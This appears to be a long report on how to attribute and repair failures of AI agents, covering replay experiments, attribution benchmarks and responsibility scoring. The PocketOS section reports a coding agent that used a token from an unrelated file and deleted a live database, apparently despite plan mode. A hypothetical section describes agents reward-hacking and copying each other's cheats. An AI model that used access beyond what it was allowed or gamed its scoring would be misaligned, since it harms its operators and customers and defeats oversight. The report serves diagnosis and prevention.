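Totals over many runs can be more reliable than individual answers. In Zhang and colleagues' original test, all three procedures identified the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often, although each found the exact step in fewer than 10% of long runs. If a judge attributes 60 of the retailer's 100 failed runs to retrieval, the platform team has good reason to check the index first.

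However, totals don't correct an error that the judge makes every time. If it regularly names the symptom, as the models did when Zhu and Pu removed content from the telemetry, more runs only make the mistaken pattern look stronger. The retailer should have an engineer diagnose a random sample of the runs without seeing the judge's answers, then compare the engineer's diagnoses with the judge's.

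These tests measured how often a judge agrees with human labels, but none measured whether a company repaired its agents sooner. The retailer could measure that by giving engineers the judge's suggestion for a random half of its failed runs and recording how long each diagnosis takes and how often the error returns.

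## Testing whether an attribution is right

Judges and human annotators have to guess what would have happened if an agent had acted differently at some step. An engineer can test the guess by replaying the run. The engineer restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step, lets the agent continue, and compares the results with those of runs that keep the original step.

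For the $480 refund, the engineer would load the copy of the document index that security made during the incident, the same model version and the conversation up to step 3. Retrieval would return the 60-day policy again in some runs and the 30-day policy in others. If the agent usually pays with the 60-day policy and refuses with the 30-day policy, the choice of document made the difference.

### Why one rerun is not enough

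Suppose an engineer replays a failed run ten times without any change, and it fails eight times. With the suspected step corrected, it fails twice in ten runs. The failure rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a difference of 0.6. The usual rough 95% interval is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 10) = 0.6 ± 0.35,

or 0.25 to 0.95. The correction very probably helps, but ten runs in each group leave the size of the effect wide open. With 40 runs in each group and the same failure rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.42 and 0.78.

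The engineer would have learned much less from a single corrected run. This agent succeeds in two runs out of ten without correction, so one success could easily be luck. One failure wouldn't rule out the step as the cause either, since the corrected agent still fails in two runs out of ten.

Agents recover by chance often enough to affect these tests. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, with tasks that included compensation for late deliveries. The researchers had already discarded failures from which the agent often recovered. Even so, when they restarted the agents at a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

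The test compares each proposed correction with a placebo, in which the agent's own action runs again at the same step. The score is the success rate after the correction minus the success rate after the placebo, with five continuations for each. With corrections from Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, 55.8% of continuations succeeded, which gave a score of 51.3 percentage points after subtracting the placebo rate. None of the differences between models was statistically clear, so the ranking means little, but the size of the effect shows that models can often find a correction that works.

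*VERSE* (2026) describes a precaution that takes less computation, which is to count a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. If a run succeeds by luck one time in five, two runs in a row both succeed by luck only one time in 25.

Twenty complete replays of the refund run would send about a million tokens to the model. For a coding agent that sends 20 million tokens per run, twenty replays would send up to 400 million, so a company may have to reserve replay for its most serious failures.

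### Restoring the original conditions

If the replayed agent uses the live payment service, it may pay the customer another $480 each time, so the engineer needs a test copy of every service the agent can change. Recorded responses are easier to set up, but they can replace the test copies only while the agent makes the same calls as before. After a correction, the agent may send the order system a query that has no recorded response.

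The replay also has to use the date of the original run. The order was 45 days old when the agent refunded it. If the engineer replays the run three weeks later with the current date, the order is 66 days old and the agent should refuse the refund even under the old policy, so the failure would seem to have gone away by itself.

If the provider has retired the model version that handled the refund, a replay with its successor can't establish what caused the original failure. The replay may still be worth running to find out whether the retailer's current agent makes the same mistake.

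A saved state can easily leave out a condition that affects the replay. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, which determines when the next tool fails. When they restored that position too, every copy matched the original run.

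These differences never changed the final result, and no model was involved, so their practical importance is unclear. But they show that comparing copies with one another is not enough of a check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who uses replay to explain a failure to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. They did not find this figure for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

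Requiring an exact match can also be too strict. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 did. Most of the mismatches came from login tokens that printed a different expiry time. When printed output was left out of the comparison, 66 runs matched under the original settings and 70 matched with the reset. An engineer who replays a live agent can't dismiss such differences as easily, because a model may react to any text it receives.

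### Deciding what the correct step would have been

The engineer knows what retrieval should have returned for the refund, because the retailer has a current policy. Knowing what a planning agent should have decided is much harder, and two reasonable corrections to the same step can lead to different results.

Canale and Soulis give an example in which an agent worked out a customer's compensation for a late delivery but failed the final check because the email was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a new email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had the agent look up an order at step 34, but chose different orders. The agent succeeded in three of five continuations after Fable's lookup and one of five after Sonnet's. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised a refund at step 42 from 2.66 to 12.26, and all five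 continuations failed, whereas three of five had succeeded with the agent's own refund.

If correcting a step doesn't fix the failure, that step may still be the cause, because the correction itself may have been wrong. A successful correction can also mislead, because if its writer knows the right answer and includes it, almost any step will look like the cause. Canale and Soulis reduce this risk by deleting free-text explanations from the replacement action, so that a model writing the correction can't use them to give the agent a plan.

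The replay should also start before the error did any damage. If the payment has already gone out, changing "60 days" to "30 days" in the conversation leaves the money with the customer, and the agent faces a situation that a correct run would not have produced.

### AgenTracer: labels from replay and planted faults

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replay to label failures without human annotators. A different group built Who&When.

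The procedure begins at the first step of a failed run. An analyser model receives the whole run, any error messages and the correct answer, and proposes a small correction to that step that should not give the solution away. The system then reruns everything after that step. If the task still fails, the analyser moves on to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled as the cause of the failure.

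For successful runs, the procedure corrupts the action at a randomly chosen step and reruns the rest. If the task now fails, the corrupted step becomes the label.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected more than 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems and used them to train a judge with 8 billion parameters. The judge outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Its feedback also raised the performance of existing agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

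The labels are less certain than they look, because the published algorithm tries each correction once and stops at the first success. If the real error is at step 11 and a rerun from any earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the procedure has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of stopping too early. Labels from planted faults can also be wrong, because a run that succeeded once may fail the next time even without the fault. Repeating the runs alongside an unchanged control group would expose both kinds of error, but it would take many more runs.

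### TraceElephant: complete inputs and runnable systems

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built the TraceElephant benchmark because they found that Who&When records what agents wrote but omits the full instructions and context they received, which a developer would normally have. They judged that for at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When, the agents' outputs alone were not enough for reliable attribution.

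Three agent systems produced 380 runs on research, web and programming tasks, of which 220 failed. Software placed between the agents and the model recorded every request and response. Each trace comes with its inputs, the agents' configuration and a version of the system that a developer can rerun.

Three annotators with experience of building such systems labelled the failures. Chen and colleagues measured their initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

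The table shows results for a judge that could look up individual steps in the trace. The judge used GPT-4o, an old model, and was given either the correct answer to the task or the test results.

| Evidence | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Complete inputs greatly improved accuracy in finding the step, but replay added only three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 failures. When the judge didn't have the correct answer, replay added 1.5 points.

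This is weak evidence against replay, because Chen and colleagues tested a very limited form of it. The judge named up to three candidate steps and predicted what each should have produced. For each candidate, the method replayed the task up to that step, altered the step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked the next three steps. It didn't run the task to the end, so it tested only whether the agent's behaviour changed as the judge predicted, and that prediction could be wrong. Chen and colleagues chose three steps because longer continuations introduced more random variation and because many failures came from the agent system's design, which one correction could not repair.

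Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems. The judge located 8% of errors made in the first third of a run and 52% of errors made in the last third, probably because an early planning mistake often has no visible effect until much later. Chen and colleagues also tried to include AgenTracer in the comparison, but they found no runnable code and could not reproduce its reported accuracy.

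### Planted errors that give themselves away

Planting an error in an agent's run shows where the resulting failure began. *Who&When Pro* (2026), the successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures produced this way. Its pipeline exactly replays the start of a successful run, introduces an error at one step and lets the agent continue. *ReCast* (2026) notes that the benchmark keeps only the errors that turn a success into a failure. The exact replay addresses a criticism of AgenTracer, reported by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, that the part of the run before the planted error can also change.

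But a planted error can be too easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, an October audit of three benchmarks, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier to score each step by its words. The classifier handles one step at a time, so it can't check a statement against an earlier step. They tested it on the two parts of Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. It found all 311 errors in the part for ALFAgent, a text-game agent, and 95.2% of the 3,276 in the part for smolagents. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

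In one of those runs, the agent writes that a book "has been accounted for" although it has not found the book. The audit doesn't show whether the classifier succeeds because such mistakes are obvious from the sentence alone or because planting an error leaves traces in the wording.

ALFAgent's runs contain a second cue. The benchmark plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and in ALFAgent the steps after the error contain no reasoning. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao moved this cue by adding plausible reasoning to the later steps, without moving the error.

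| Judge | Original accuracy | Loss after the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen models trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7–100% | 31–99 points |

The trained judges had learned to find the mistake by relying on where the reasoning stops. A company that chose one for its near-perfect score would get a poor debugger, because its own agents' reasoning doesn't stop at the mistake.

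Deng and colleagues report that DeFA, their method of tracing an error through a run, scored 80.3% on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, where the errors were planted. The same model scored 69.7% on those runs by reading the whole trace, so DeFA added about 11 points. On the original Who&When, which contains natural failures, DeFA scored 52.7% and reading the whole trace scored 17.9%. Much of the 80.3% is therefore probably due to planted errors being easier to spot.

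DeFA is a set of prompts and was not trained on the labels, so it has probably not learned the missing-reasoning cue. Obvious wording would still help it, as it would help any judge. The 52.7% figure is the better guide to performance on natural failures.

### Guessing by position, and other easy scores

A method can also score well because the labeled steps tend to fall at the same point in a run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests.

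To find out why, they replayed failures in simulated airline and retail customer service and looked for the first database change that put the correct result out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, often by handing the customer to a person, and by convention the label went to the point where it stopped. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

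If the refund agent abandons a valid request, there may also be no harmful step to find. Asking why the agent stopped is more useful than forcing a judge to pick a step to blame, because the judge will only pick the end of the conversation.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend measuring how much more accurate the judge is than the best rule that picks a step by its position alone. In Who&When Pro's text runs, Xu and Gao found that a rule naming the last or second-to-last step was right 51.4% of the time. If that rule is equally accurate on DeFA's 300 runs, which come from a selected subset, DeFA beats it by about 29 points. Replay is less vulnerable to guessing by position. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

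A benchmark's mix of planted and natural failures can change which method looks better. In AFTraj, another benchmark in the audit, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that used only the current turn were each right on 82 of 163 failures. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The planted and natural errors also cover different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. A company's failures are natural, so it should prefer GPT-4.1 despite the tie.

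A judge's score also depends on the scoring rule. In the Aegis benchmark (unrelated to the Aegis gate), a judge has to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. On micro-F1, which gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent. A manager who sends repair work to the owner of each named agent should look at the exact-match rate, because each wrongly named agent wastes a team's time.

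### When several steps are defensible

Annotators can disagree even when they have the same complete evidence, because they may apply different rules. TraceElephant's annotators looked for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blamed that component. The decisive step in the refund case is the validator's approval at step 5 under that rule, but it is still retrieval at step 3 under Who&When's rule, which picks the earliest decisive mistake.

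Some researchers conclude that there is often no single correct label. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs, giving a reason and a better action for each. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they find different steps at fault.

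The benchmark MP-Bench preserves disagreement among experts and ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them, so a step that all three marked is first in line for repair. When models answered several times, their answers included many of the experts' different attributions. The study concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated models by marking reasonable answers wrong.

That conclusion is only partly convincing, because people agree much more when the task has firm rules. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators looked for one critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.91 for simulated customer service and 0.67 for long programming tasks. The MP-Bench experts also answered a looser question, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. A refund agent with a written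 policy is more like the customer-service runs than like open-ended research.

Broad categories of cause are easier still to identify. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), human agreement on the type of cause of failures in programming tests was 0.929, and the best judge, which could run code, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

A single label can be useful for repair even if other labels are defensible, because it gives an engineer somewhere to start. Qi and colleagues examined a sample of 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.62 small mistakes in each, with the agent later repairing 61.9% of the non-critical ones. When they turned each diagnosis into advice and ran the task again, success rose by 10.8% on average. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve the written skills that agents load, which raised accuracy on later tasks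 by 6 to 15 percentage points over the existing method.

In Canale and Soulis's replays, corrections at the step that most other models chose gained 48.1 points over the placebo, while corrections elsewhere gained 30.5. That step was usually the better place to intervene, but correcting a different step often worked too.

One label is therefore enough to start repairing the refund agent, but not to decide which team is accountable for the loss. Either retrieval or the validator could count as the failing step, depending on how that term is defined. The retailer should choose the definition before an incident, when nobody knows which team will benefit from it.

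### A checklist for accepting an automated attribution

1. **Write down the definition.** The report should state whether the judge looked for the earliest mistake, the last missed chance to stop the harm, or every contributing step.
2. **Check what the judge received.** It needs the inputs to each step and the versions of the documents, and it must be free to answer that the evidence fits more than one origin.
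3. **Test the judge on the company's own failures.** On the sample that engineers diagnosed independently, it should beat a rule that always names the last step.
4. **Plant a fault that resembles a real one.** *TRACE* (2026) describes a payment instruction that says "under $50,000" where the current policy says $25,000, so that a $45,000 invoice goes to the wrong department. The retailer can do the same with a refund window in a test copy. Success here is only a minimum.
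5. **Reproduce the failure unchanged.** If the agent no longer fails with the original date, documents, model and tool settings, the engineer has not restored the run or the failure was partly luck.
6. **Specify the correction before the replay.** It should repair only the suspected step and should not contain the answer to the task.
7. **Run both versions several times, to the end.** Ten runs each can reveal a large effect. The engineer should fix the number in advance, so as not to stop at the first success.
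8. **Test the strongest rival.** For the refund, that means giving the validator the current policy while retrieval still returns the old one. If both corrections stop the payment, the report should list both.
9. **Have a named person sign the finding.** That person should review the replay results before the retailer blames a team or claims money from the vendor.

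## From the failing step to root causes and responsible owners

After an engineer confirms the failing step, the company still has to find the conditions that made the failure possible and the people who can change them. This can be hard even when everyone agrees on the step. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small maker of booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Nobody disputes which command deleted it, but the founder, the cloud provider and many onlookers disagreed about whose fault it was.

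### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes an agent doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

1. The agent came across a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.
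2. It searched for an API token, a key that lets software send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send a `volumeDelete` request. Railway's system deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates it to Friday, April 24. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

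*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's response by Abdelwahab, confirms the command, the borrowed token and the immediate deletion, but differs from Crane's account on the token and the backups. Crane says every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab says customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one covered the whole account, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. This dispute matters less than it seems because those limits control where a token works, not what it can do there. A token limited to the live environment could probably still have deleted the live database.

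Crane also says that the backups were on the deleted volume and were lost with it. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies offsite. Either way, Crane could at first restore only a three-month-old copy.

Railway probably recovered all the data in the end. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both sides say the data is back, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full". A later article, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), still gives the old backup and its gaps as the outcome, but also quotes Railway saying it had restored the data. That outcome seems to apply only to the first two days.

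Crane complained of having no answer after 30 hours, while Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says the repair took 30 minutes. Both can be true, because Cooper counts from when he and Crane connected. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the ticket.

It is unclear whether the agent should have been able to act at all. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, quotes a later post in which Crane says Cursor was in plan mode, where the agent is supposed to change nothing until the user approves. If the quotation is accurate, one of Cursor's controls failed. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

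### What each party could have changed

| Party | Possible change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Report the mismatch and stop; check which systems used the volume | Prevents the deletion, but nobody can count on it |
| Cursor | Hold destructive commands for a person, outside the model; keep the agent away from unrelated credentials | Prevents it, if the software recognises a deletion inside an ordinary web request |
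| Anthropic | Train and test the model to ask before using a credential it happens to find | Makes it less likely |
| Railway | Delay deletions through the API; keep backups longer than the volume; offer tokens limited to one operation | Makes the deletion reversible, or blocks it |
| PocketOS | Keep the token out of the agent's reach; keep a tested backup with another company | Prevents this deletion; shortens the outage after any other |

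An agent can't be responsible for its own repair, so its row needs an owner from one of the other rows. PocketOS had given the agent written rules, but the one in the agent's "confession" forbids destructive git commands, which act on code repositories, so it did not literally cover deleting a storage volume.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that an agent would answer "yes" to an ordinary prompt. One commenter had built services that list what a request would delete and return a code approving only that deletion. The code would help here only if the service sent it to a person.

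Railway instead chose to delay deletions. Its website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and its API now does the same for volumes and backups. The delay protects customers no matter who sent the request, if somebody notices in time. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which leaves no token on the user's disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

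Railway had a warning 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. Another customer (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*) had used the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the website. The customer describes the choice of volume as their own mistake, so keeping agents away from Railway would have left people exposed to the same danger.

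### Two rules for the same refund

Unlike the PocketOS case, the $480 refund had a check between the error and the harm. Under the Who&When rule, the failing step is the retrieval at step 3. Under the rule Chen and colleagues used for TraceElephant, it is the validator's approval at step 5, because catching the mistake was the validator's job.

Chen and colleagues also give a formal version, in which the failing step is the first one after which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. For the refund, the result depends on the meaning of "feasible":

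- If it covers only what the system would normally do, the refund was inevitable from step 3, because a validator that reads only the old policy will approve it.
- If it includes the validator doing its job properly, the refund became inevitable at step 5.
- If it includes any possible event, such as an outage at the payment service, the refund became inevitable only at step 7, when the money went out.

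The verbal version, which depends on each component's job, is more useful than the formula, but it works only if somebody has written down the validator's job.

The choice of rule also affects how teams behave. Suppose retrieval returns the wrong policy for 100 of 10,000 refunds a month and an improved validator misses 10% of those errors, so ten wrong refunds go out each month. If managers always trace wrong refunds to the earliest error, the owner of the index has a reason to clean it up. Halving the retrieval errors would cut the wrong refunds to five. But the validator's owner never appears in a finding and has little reason to maintain the check. If the validator's miss rate then rises to 20%, the number of wrong refunds returns to ten a month.

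If managers instead look for the missed check, the validator's owner has a reason to halve the miss rate. But the index's owner can then rely on the validator, and if retrieval errors double, the total is back to ten. Teams may also describe their checks as narrowly as possible, or decline to build them, because a team without a validator can't be held responsible for a missed error. At the retailer, this rule would leave the customer-policy team out of the finding, although that team issued the new refund window without making sure somebody withdrew the old one.

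The retailer should therefore record the point where the error entered and every check that should have stopped it, and assign a separate owner to each. The platform team runs both the index and the validator, so a different person on that team should own each.

### Scoring each party's contribution

Some researchers want to calculate responsibility instead of choosing a step. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution as

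κ = P(harm with the party's decisions) − P(harm without them).

The second probability is for an imagined run in which the party's role still exists but its relevant decisions do not, and other conditions stay the same as far as possible. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. The standard is what a well-informed person in that role should have expected, so a company can't escape responsibility by keeping poor records. The shares add up to at most 1. Any remainder goes to institutions, such as standards bodies and regulators, that could have closed the gap but did not.

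The proposal's foreseeability condition is useful. The customer who asked for the $480 refund was a necessary cause of the payment, with a κ of 1, but had no way of knowing about the outdated policy and so has no share. In the PocketOS case, Railway could hardly call the harm unforeseeable after the April 13 report. But the condition is all-or-nothing, so a company that received a specific warning 11 days earlier counts the same as one that should have read the documentation more closely.

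The formula works poorly when several parties are involved. Suppose the PocketOS loss had four necessary conditions: the agent chose to delete, it could access the token, the token allowed deletion, and Railway's system deleted immediately. If any one of these had been absent, the data would have survived. Each condition therefore has a κ of 1 − 0 = 1, and the four values add up to 4.

Hu and colleagues expect the limit on the total to turn such scores into shares, but the limit doesn't determine how large each share is. Their conditions allow all four shares to be 25%, with nothing left for institutions, or all four to be 10%, with 60% left.

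Suppose two agents each send a valid command to delete the same volume, a case philosophers call over-determination. Without either command, the other still destroys the data, so each agent's κ is 1 − 1 = 0. Neither agent is held responsible, and all the responsibility falls on institutions, even if both agents could foresee the harm. Hu and colleagues include a condition meant to stop anyone from using a system's complexity to avoid responsibility, but it applies only to parties with a κ above zero.

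The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a coalition, handles both cases. Each party's score is the amount by which it raises the probability of harm when it joins the others, averaged over every possible order of joining. Four necessary conditions can join in 24 orders. The harm occurs only when the last one joins, and each is last in six orders, so each scores 6/24, or a quarter. With two sufficient commands, whichever joins first causes the harm. Each is first in one of the two orders, so each scores a half.

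| Case | κ | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Four conditions, all necessary | 1 each | 1/4 each |
| Two agents, each sending a sufficient command | 0 each | 1/2 each |
| Two agents, either of which can delete with one shared token | Token 1; agents 0 each | Token 2/3; agents 1/6 each |

The last row shows how the scores can guide repairs. Removing the token would have saved the data, but removing one agent would not have.

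But a Shapley value depends on how the investigator divides up the parties. If the investigator scores the four conditions separately, and Railway is responsible for two of them (the token's powers and the immediate deletion), Railway's score is one half. Counting Railway, PocketOS and the agent's suppliers as three parties, each of them necessary, gives Railway one third for the same event. The method also needs a probability for every combination of the parties or conditions being scored, and four conditions have 16 combinations. Replaying each combination ten times would take 160 runs and give only rough estimates.

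Neither score is enough to determine moral or legal responsibility. Both measure what made a difference, but responsibility also depends on who had a duty to act, what they knew, and how easily they could have prevented the harm. Finance foresaw that a $500 limit would let some wrong refunds through, but it may have been reasonable to accept those errors in order to pay customers quickly. Courts apply their own tests, and a contract can divide a loss in proportions that match neither score.

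Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor" and don't claim that anyone can observe it directly. Their experiments estimate only part of it. They trained monitors to predict from the early steps of a run whether it would fail, and these did much better than chance on four benchmarks. In one example, from a benchmark of web tasks, the monitor flags a badly aimed search query, where the failure risk is 0.51. They attribute this to the skill's developer, who they say should have set limits on the search. A high risk after such a query doesn't show that a better-written skill would have lowered it. Testing that would require changing the skill and running the tasks again.

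### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers have long dealt with accidents in which several parts contributed and some worked exactly as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to analyse such accidents. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, rather than as a chain of events that starts with one broken part. In STAMP, people, software and organisations are controllers that issue instructions, receive feedback and act on a model of the situation that may be wrong.

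CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is Leveson's procedure for investigating an accident in this way. Investigators establish the events and the limits that the system broke, map who controls what, and ask why each controller's actions made sense at the time. They then look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommend changes. For PocketOS, asking why each controller's actions made sense might produce this table.

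| Controller | Mistaken picture | Feedback that could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The volume belonged only to the staging environment | A reply listing the systems that used the volume |
| Crane | The token could change only domains | A list of the token's powers when he created it |
| Crane | The backups would survive a deletion | A practice restore |
| Railway's API team | Anyone who sends a delete command means it | The customer report of April 13 |
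| Railway's support engineer | A colleague was handling the ticket | A named person on every ticket |

The entry for the agent relies on what the agent wrote afterwards, which is poor evidence of its reasons. The evidence for the other entries is stronger. Crane describes the misunderstandings about the token and the backups, and Abdelwahab says that agents are stretching the assumptions behind the API.

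Failure attribution would never identify the support engineer's mistake, because the run ended before the ticket existed. But that mistake turned what could have been a short outage into one of more than 30 hours. CAST is better at finding conditions like this than a search for the failing step.

It also takes longer and doesn't rank its findings. An analysis that lists 20 contributing conditions can leave a company with 20 recommendations and no idea where to start, and a manager can use the length of the list to avoid responsibility. The full analysis is worth the effort after the loss of a live database, but for a single $480 refund, the retailer can stop after drawing the control structure, which takes an afternoon.

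### The moral crumple zone and the Amazon dispute

An investigation that stops too early often blames the nearest human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the companies behind it, even if the operator had little control. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in a situation they had had little chance to practise because of automation.

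The rule used for TraceElephant could have this effect if the validator is a person. For example, a reviewer might approve the 300th refund of the day from a screen that shows only the agent's explanation. Under the rule, the failing step would be the reviewer's, because they were the last one able to stop the refund. Before blaming the reviewer, the retailer should ask whether they had the authority to refuse, the facts needed to decide and enough time to read them.

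Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes two disputes over whether to attribute outages at Amazon to AI. According to the Financial Times, an outage at Amazon's cloud service in December 2025 followed changes that engineers had allowed the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, to make. Amazon called the outage a "user error". In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting after several outages of its website and app. Internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of these incidents involved AI and that AI was not its cause.

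Outsiders can't tell whether the outage was an AI error or a user error without the records of the changes, and it could have been both. Two separate questions would be more useful. First, would the same change have caused the same outage if an engineer had typed it? If so, the same safeguard is missing in both cases. Second, would an engineer have made that change at all? If not, the tool made the outage more likely, and its permissions need attention.

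Amazon's fuller statement about the March incident partly answers the first question. Nolan reports that the company blames a mistake by one team of engineers but adds that its own systems let the damage spread too far. In this account, those systems are a root cause, and somebody at Amazon presumably owns them. The shorter explanation, "user error", holds only the engineer responsible. Blaming AI would be just as incomplete, because it would omit the managers who decided what Kiro could change without review.

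People can also use the idea of a crumple zone to excuse someone for decisions that were under their control. Cooper described the PocketOS deletion as the work of a "rogue customer AI", many commenters on Hacker News blamed Crane, and Crane blamed the vendors in his post and admitted almost no fault. Crane was misled about the token, but unlike a reviewer who can't change the screen, he had full authority over where his company kept its credentials and backups.

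### When cheating spreads between agents

Sometimes every run has a failing step, but that step explains very little. In a hypothetical case, a company runs 250 agents that can see some of one another's work. Some start reward hacking (getting credit for a task by exploiting how it is scored), and others copy them.

Suppose that 40% of the agents that can see a cheating neighbour's work also cheat, compared with 2% of the rest.

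A judge that reads the traces one at a time would find a clear decisive error in each, the step where that agent cheated, and might report dozens of separate faults for the company to repair. But if exposure to a neighbour explains the whole difference between 40% and 2%, about 38 of every 40 cheats in exposed agents would not have happened without that exposure. The record therefore has to show which other agents' work each agent could see, and investigators have to compare runs as well as read them.

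Finding the first cheater would not help much. At a 2% rate, about five of the 250 agents will cheat without an example to follow, so if the company removes one, others can still start the spread. The company should instead fix the scoring that accepts a cheat and the shared workspace that shows it to other agents. If agents copy a cheat even after the scoring has rejected it, better scoring alone won't be enough. The workspace's owner should keep suspect output away from other agents until someone has checked it, and then measure whether neighbouring agents cheat less often.

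### From each root cause to an owner, a repair and a test

The following procedure combines these methods. It starts from a failing step that somebody has already tested.

1. **Describe the harm without a cause.** "The agent paid $480 on an order outside the refund window" is enough.
2. **List where the error entered and every check that missed it.** Include what made the harm larger or slower to repair, even if it came after the run.
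3. **Remove each condition in turn.** Ask whether the harm would still have occurred, and replay the run if the answer is uncertain. Then remove conditions in pairs, so as not to miss two causes that were each sufficient.
4. **Keep asking why until the answer is something a person can change.** "The model made a mistake" and "someone was careless" are both too early to stop.
5. **Name the owner by authority.** The owner is the person who can change the condition, who may not be the one closest to the mistake. If nobody can, the executive who could grant that authority owns the condition until someone else does.
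6. **Write the repair as a change to the system, with a date.** An instruction to take more care does not count.
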